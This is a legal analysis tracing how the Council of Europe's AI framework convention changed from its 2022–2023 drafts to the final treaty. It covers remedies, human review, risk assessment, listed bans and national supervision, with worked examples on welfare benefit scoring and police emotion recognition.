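Article 14(1) of the Council of Europe's final treaty requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and consistent with the Party's legal system. To support these remedies, states must ensure that people can complain to a competent authority and that relevant information about certain systems is documented. When those systems inform decisions, the information must be sufficient for the people affected to contest the decisions.

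The documentation duty applies only to systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights". Article 15(1) similarly entitles people to effective procedural safeguards only where a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The Explanatory Report confirms that both phrases set a threshold and leaves each state to judge whether a system meets it.

This condition is a clearer example of a severity threshold than anything in the Revised Zero Draft. It replaced the earlier condition that AI had to take or substantially inform a decision. The new condition is wider in one respect, because it can cover surveillance that leads to no decision, but it excludes systems that determine decisions with only minor effects on rights.

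Article 14(1) covers any violation for which existing law requires a remedy, whether or not the harm is significant. The rules on information and procedural safeguards apply only to significant harms, and critics fairly object that human rights law does not normally set such a threshold for granting a remedy. In practice, a remedy is of little use to someone who does not know that AI was involved. The Explanatory Report acknowledges that people may be unaware of the harm or lack the information to act on it.

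Under Article 15(2), states must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know they are interacting with AI. A state could therefore comply by making a genuine effort, even if some people were not told. The Explanatory Report cites chatbots on government websites as a likely case for notification. It excludes cases where the use of AI is obvious or where notification would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some law enforcement work.

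The treaty's text does not mention human review. The December 2023 draft still recognised its importance in the opening words of Article 15, but the final version omitted them. According to the Explanatory Report, effective guarantees should "for instance" include human oversight, including review of a decision before or after it is made, by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This could support an argument for human review, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty and cannot create a right that the text leaves out.

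### Applying existing rights

The main defence of these changes is that the treaty was meant to apply existing rights to AI. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, no provision is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". Switzerland made a similar argument in 2022, asking that the convention build on existing international law and expand it only where necessary. On this view, removing a right from the text does little harm, because people keep whatever protection they already have under constitutions, human rights treaties and data protection law.

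This describes the final treaty well, but not the drafts. The preambles of both drafts referred to filling "any legal gaps" in human rights treaties, and Article 1 of the Revised Zero Draft stated that the convention "establishes certain fundamental principles, rules and rights". The final treaty contains neither phrase. The change was therefore substantive, because the earlier texts were intended to add to existing law where it fell short.

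How much people lost depends on where they live. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Zero Draft would have gone further on paper, even in the EU, because its right to human review also covered decisions that AI substantially informed but did not make alone. People in countries with weak data protection and few ways to appeal against officials could have lost much more.

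The final treaty adds to existing duties. The Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations" in discussing the thresholds in Articles 14 and 15. A state that has never required its agencies to document their AI systems may have to start doing so.

### A benefit refused on an AI score

A welfare agency uses software to score disability benefit claims for fraud risk. A caseworker sees one claim's high score, agrees with it and refuses the benefit. Because the agency is a public authority, the treaty's rules apply to it whatever the state has decided about private companies.

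Under the Zero Draft, an agency would have needed a legal basis before introducing software to score claimants, and the necessity and proportionality of the scoring would have had to be checked. Caseworkers would have received training on the software's limitations. Articles 5 to 7 of the Revised Zero Draft required no such advance check, although the scoring had to respect human rights. Under the final treaty, the state must ensure that the scoring is consistent with its human rights obligations. The Explanatory Report lists welfare benefits among the uses whose risks states should consider.

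The Zero Draft would have entitled the claimant to know that AI had informed the refusal and, where appropriate, to receive an explanation in plain language. The Revised Zero Draft would have required the agency to mention the AI only where appropriate, but any notice had to be accessible to the claimant and contain enough information to challenge the refusal. Under either draft, national law might have kept some fraud indicators secret. Under the final treaty, the claimant's access to information depends first on whether the state accepts that the software could significantly affect human rights.

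The claimant then asks for a person to review the case. The Zero Draft gave a right to human review even though a caseworker had signed the refusal, because the score had substantially informed the decision. The Revised Zero Draft kept the right only if the refusal affected a human right, so the agency might have argued that the claim concerned only an entitlement under national law. Under the final treaty, the claimant can complain to a competent authority and, if the effect on human rights is significant, is entitled to effective procedural safeguards. Those safeguards might include human review, but the Explanatory Report allows that review to happen before the decision. If the caseworker had the necessary training and authority, the agency could argue that the caseworker had already carried out the review.

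## Risk assessment, bans and supervision

Notice and human review help people after an AI system has affected them. The drafts also tried to prevent harm by having states assess risks and restrict or ban the most dangerous uses of AI. The Zero Draft set out detailed rules for this, but the Chair removed many of them within six months.

### A common method for assessing risk

Article 11 of the Council of Europe's Zero Draft required every Party to adopt a method for assessing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method had to apply to public and private bodies and contain "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems with "significant levels of risk". It also had to cover combinations of systems. For example, a number-plate reader and a program that predicts people's movements become more intrusive when a police force links them.

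Each national method had to follow the model in the appendix, which was still empty. Putting the model there would have made it easier to update, because Article 21 let the Parties revise it by unanimous decision. The change would take effect 30 days after notification. An ordinary amendment also needed approval from the Committee of Ministers and formal acceptance by every Party.

In the Council of Europe's compilation of comments from September 2022, Türkiye assumed that the appendix would contain HUDERIA, which CAHAI had worked on as an impact assessment for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Türkiye found the draft too general for a binding treaty and asked the CAI to bring back CAHAI's more detailed work, especially on risk levels and bans. Sweden asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden. Microsoft supported a common approach but wanted Article 11 to emphasise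 broad principles. It suggested that developers assess a system's intended use and that the organisations using it assess its actual use.

ALLAI expected the method to be "the crucial leverage point" for carrying out the treaty and warned against leaving too many controversies to a technical document. This concern was reasonable because governments had not yet agreed on the criteria that would have determined, for instance, whether a hospital's diagnostic software came under the stricter rules.

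### Significant and unacceptable risk

If the method showed that a system posed a significant risk, Article 12 required the state to make providers and users apply "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" and keep records. The requirements had to be proportionate to the risk and take account of the aims in Article 15, which included equality before the law and extra safeguards for medical data. Systems that did not pose a significant risk were still subject to the general principles in Article 5 and the safeguards in Article 7.

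Article 13 required states to make it legally possible to impose a full or partial moratorium or ban where a risk was "unacceptable". States could use these measures only if they had an objective basis for finding the risk unacceptable and, after careful examination, had found no other way to reduce it. They also needed an independent review procedure for lifting the measure if the risk fell sufficiently. A state that created this power but never used it could still have complied.

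### The listed bans

Article 14 banned three practices outright, without requiring a risk assessment first:

- Public authorities could not use AI with biometrics (data about the body or behaviour, such as face images) "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals".
- Neither public nor private bodies could use certain kinds of social scoring to decide who received essential services. The ban covered unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the original data, and treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate to people's behaviour.
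- Public authorities could not use AI for other purposes that were incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and were not necessary in a democratic society.

The second ban would have prohibited a housing office from refusing someone a flat because software had lowered their score for returning library books late.

The first ban could be read as covering all biometric identification of people, or only identifying, categorising or inferring their emotions. ALLAI and the International Commission of Jurists read it narrowly and wanted it widened. CAHAI's recommendation, as quoted by GPD, supports the broader reading, because it referred to "characteristics or emotions" and to mass surveillance. But under that reading, the ban would have covered even a passport gate that matches a traveller's face to a photograph, since the article had no exceptions.

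Read literally, the third ban covered only practices that failed all of its conditions, because the conditions were joined by "and". Under human rights law, an interference with privacy is unlawful if it fails even one of the usual tests, so the jurists asked the CAI to bring the clause into line with that law.

It was also unclear whether the list was final. Sweden pointed out that the draft Explanatory Report described it as "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention", which is much weaker than "shall be banned". Sweden also asked how the CAI would choose the final list.

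Other commenters disagreed about how far the bans should go. ALLAI wanted the first and third bans to cover companies too, because private power rivals public power in many areas. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested considering a limited exception for policing. Malta objected that the treaty would ban the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself. This objection has some merit, since clerks could run an equally unfair scoring scheme on paper, but software makes it much easier to score a whole population.

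### What the revision changed

Article 24 of the Council of Europe's Revised Zero Draft required each Party to give providers and users "effective guidance" on assessing and reducing risks. The draft did not set risk levels, list bans or provide a common model for assessment.

Article 24(3) still required states to make a moratorium or ban possible where the competent domestic authority considered it "appropriate and necessary". *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, a summary from January 2023, describes this as states reserving the right to impose such measures, but the draft was stricter and obliged states to create the power. The revision made bans easier to impose in one respect, because an authority no longer had to find an unacceptable risk or rule out other measures first. But it also removed the independent review procedure for lifting bans.

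The Revised Zero Draft broadened some duties. Article 25 required providers and users to reduce risks and keep records, whether or not a system posed significant risk. The guidance had to ensure that assessments considered the perspective of people whose rights might be affected, and that providers and users repeated the assessments throughout a system's life. The Zero Draft had neither requirement. However, the revised scope clause brought fewer systems under the treaty.

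The Revised Zero Draft turned the old Article 15's aim of fair access to public debate into a general duty, as the Council of Europe's committee on democracy and governance had wanted. It applied the article's duty to minimise harm to human rights only to systems used by public authorities, and dropped the reference to medical data.

Several changes resemble requests in the September 2022 comments, although no published record shows that the comments caused them:

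| Comment | Revised Zero Draft |
|---|---|
| Japan called Articles 13, 14 and 18 too ambitious | Shortened Article 13, dropped Article 14 and kept most of Article 18 |
| Sweden asked why Article 12 required "all necessary" measures rather than "sufficient" ones | Required "sufficient" measures |
| Türkiye wanted more detail on risk levels and bans | Removed both the levels and the listed bans |
| ALLAI wanted all the listed bans to cover companies | Removed the listed bans |

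The rules on risk changed substantively between the two drafts. The Zero Draft of June 2022 would have required every Party to ban certain practices, while the Revised Zero Draft of January 2023 would have let each Party choose to allow them, subject to its other human rights obligations. Some legal scholarship describes the two drafts as largely similar and dates the substantive changes to July 2023, which is accurate for many of the general principles and most of the final provisions, but not for the rules on risk.

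In April 2023, GPD pointed out that the "red lines" were missing. CAHAI had recommended risk categories, such as low, high and unacceptable, and had given examples of systems that might be unacceptable. GPD saw advantages in a flexible treaty but warned that states might adopt different classifications and prohibitions.

### Article 16 and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's final treaty has no risk levels either. Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and likely the harm is. Under Article 16, each Party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. In 2022 Microsoft had complained that the Zero Draft mentioned testing only in connection with supervised test environments.

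The Zero Draft already contained a more prescriptive version of the assessment requirement. Hoxtell counts the requirement as a success for campaigners, but they may have helped to preserve the idea rather than add it.

The rule on bans became weaker in the final text. Both drafts required states to make bans legally possible, but Article 16(4) requires a state only to "assess the need for" a moratorium, ban or other measure, and only for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell's summary that authorities should be allowed to impose bans therefore fits the drafts better.

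Parts of the Zero Draft survive in the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which does not bind states. The report advises states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, suggests examining other ways to reduce the risk, and calls for review procedures that could reverse a ban. It also refers to developing a method with "concrete and objective criteria", which is almost the wording of the old Article 11.

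Something similar happened to HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The CAI published it in November 2024, two months after the treaty opened for signature. According to Hoxtell, users are meant to evaluate how an AI system affects fundamental rights and democratic institutions, and to document and mitigate the risks. If HUDERIA had filled the appendix, as Türkiye expected, every Party would have had to base its national method on it. Instead, it is voluntary and open to all states, including those that have not signed the treaty.

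Hoxtell reports that some Council of Europe members and observers have piloted HUDERIA, and that 100 participants from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025. Funding for further training was uncertain. HUDERIA may encourage states to assess risks in similar ways, but they can ignore it or adapt it differently.

### Would risk levels have made the treaty stronger?

Unlike the treaty, the EU's 2024 AI Act has risk levels. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some scholars argue that the treaty's lack of levels does not necessarily weaken its obligations, because classifying systems by risk also gives developers a way to avoid requirements.

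Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system used in a listed sensitive area, such as asylum, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemptions include systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task" or prepare material for a human assessment. The developer of a program that sorts asylum files before an official reads them might call this preparation, although the sorting could influence which evidence the official notices. The Council of Europe's treaty avoids this dispute because its general obligations do not depend on a high-risk label.

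The argument is persuasive about the weaknesses of the AI Act, but less so about the treaty. The AI Act limits the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. It also sets specific duties for high-risk systems, while the treaty largely lets each state decide what the duties are. The Explanatory Report also allows states to create their own risk categories and to focus on certain types of system, so similar exemptions could reappear in national law.

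The Zero Draft would still have regulated low-risk systems, because its risk levels added duties to a set of general rules. Removing the levels therefore did not close a gap in coverage. The argument also concerns the high-risk class, and is not a reason to think the treaty would be just as strong without listed bans.

According to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, warned in March 2024 that the final treaty's general wording would undermine legal certainty and lead states to apply the treaty differently.

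### Emotion recognition by police

Suppose that police use software to analyse a suspect's face during questioning and estimate whether the person is afraid or angry.

The Zero Draft would have banned this on either reading of Article 14, with no exception for serious crime. The ban would not have covered a private employer using the same software in job interviews, although other duties might have applied.

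The Revised Zero Draft would have covered police use of AI software if the results substantially informed a decision, such as whether to keep a suspect in custody. Any interference with human rights would have had to be lawful and necessary. The police, as the AI user, and the developer, as the AI provider, would have had to take sufficient measures to reduce the risks. A domestic authority could have banned the software but would not have had to.

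Under the final treaty, the state must assess and mitigate the risks. If it considers the practice incompatible with human rights, it must also assess whether a ban or another measure is needed. Otherwise, Article 16(4) requires nothing more, though human rights law still applies. The draft Explanatory Report, as quoted in *Towards the Final Adoption*, keeps ordinary law enforcement within the treaty's scope unless national security interests are at stake. A state might therefore claim an exemption when the suspect is accused of terrorism.

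The AI Act only partly replaces the lost ban. It prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but generally classifies police use as high-risk rather than banning it.

### National supervision

Article 18 of the Zero Draft required independent and impartial national authorities to supervise compliance with the rules on risk assessment. These authorities needed sufficient resources and trained staff, and states had to provide efficient procedures for imposing bans. Japan doubted that any of the article's four paragraphs was feasible. Switzerland wanted states to have as much freedom as possible in designing national mechanisms.

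Article 29 of the Revised Zero Draft omitted the paragraph on bans but kept the other three almost unchanged. The July 2023 draft replaced "authorities" with "oversight mechanisms", and Article 26 of the final treaty requires "one or more effective mechanisms". A state may therefore have more freedom to divide oversight among existing bodies, such as a data protection authority and an equality body.

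Article 26 of the treaty is less specific than the drafts about who supervises, but its mechanisms must oversee compliance with all the treaty's obligations, while the authorities in the drafts were mainly responsible for risk assessment. The mechanisms must also be independent and impartial and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". The treaty does not list these powers, so supervision will depend largely on which ones each state considers necessary.

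### Follow-up between the Parties

At the international level, both drafts relied on a Consultation of the Parties, a periodic meeting at which governments would discuss how the treaty was working, propose amendments and give opinions on its interpretation. Under the Zero Draft, the Consultation would also have kept the risk assessment model up to date, but the Revised Zero Draft dropped this task along with the appendix.

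The International Commission of Jurists argued that government delegates would have neither the technical expertise nor the independence for this work. It proposed a committee of independent experts modelled on GREVIO, the group that monitors the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested a European expert body that would make recommendations but not supervise national authorities, and it wanted each national authority to report every year or two. GPD later called for independent oversight at both the national and the European level.

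The final treaty sets up a Conference of the Parties (Article 23), again made up of government representatives, but no expert body. The Conference can make specific recommendations on interpretation, hold public hearings and propose ways to bring in expertise. Article 24 adds a reporting duty that neither draft contained. Each Party must report on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and addresses risks from private actors, first within two years of joining and then periodically. But the treaty does not provide for independent experts to check the reports' accuracy.

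The Conference must adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus within a year after the treaty enters into force. Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify the treaty to strongly influence how much governments disclose and whether civil society can scrutinise them. Demanding reporting requirements could make the treaty more effective but could also discourage other states from joining.
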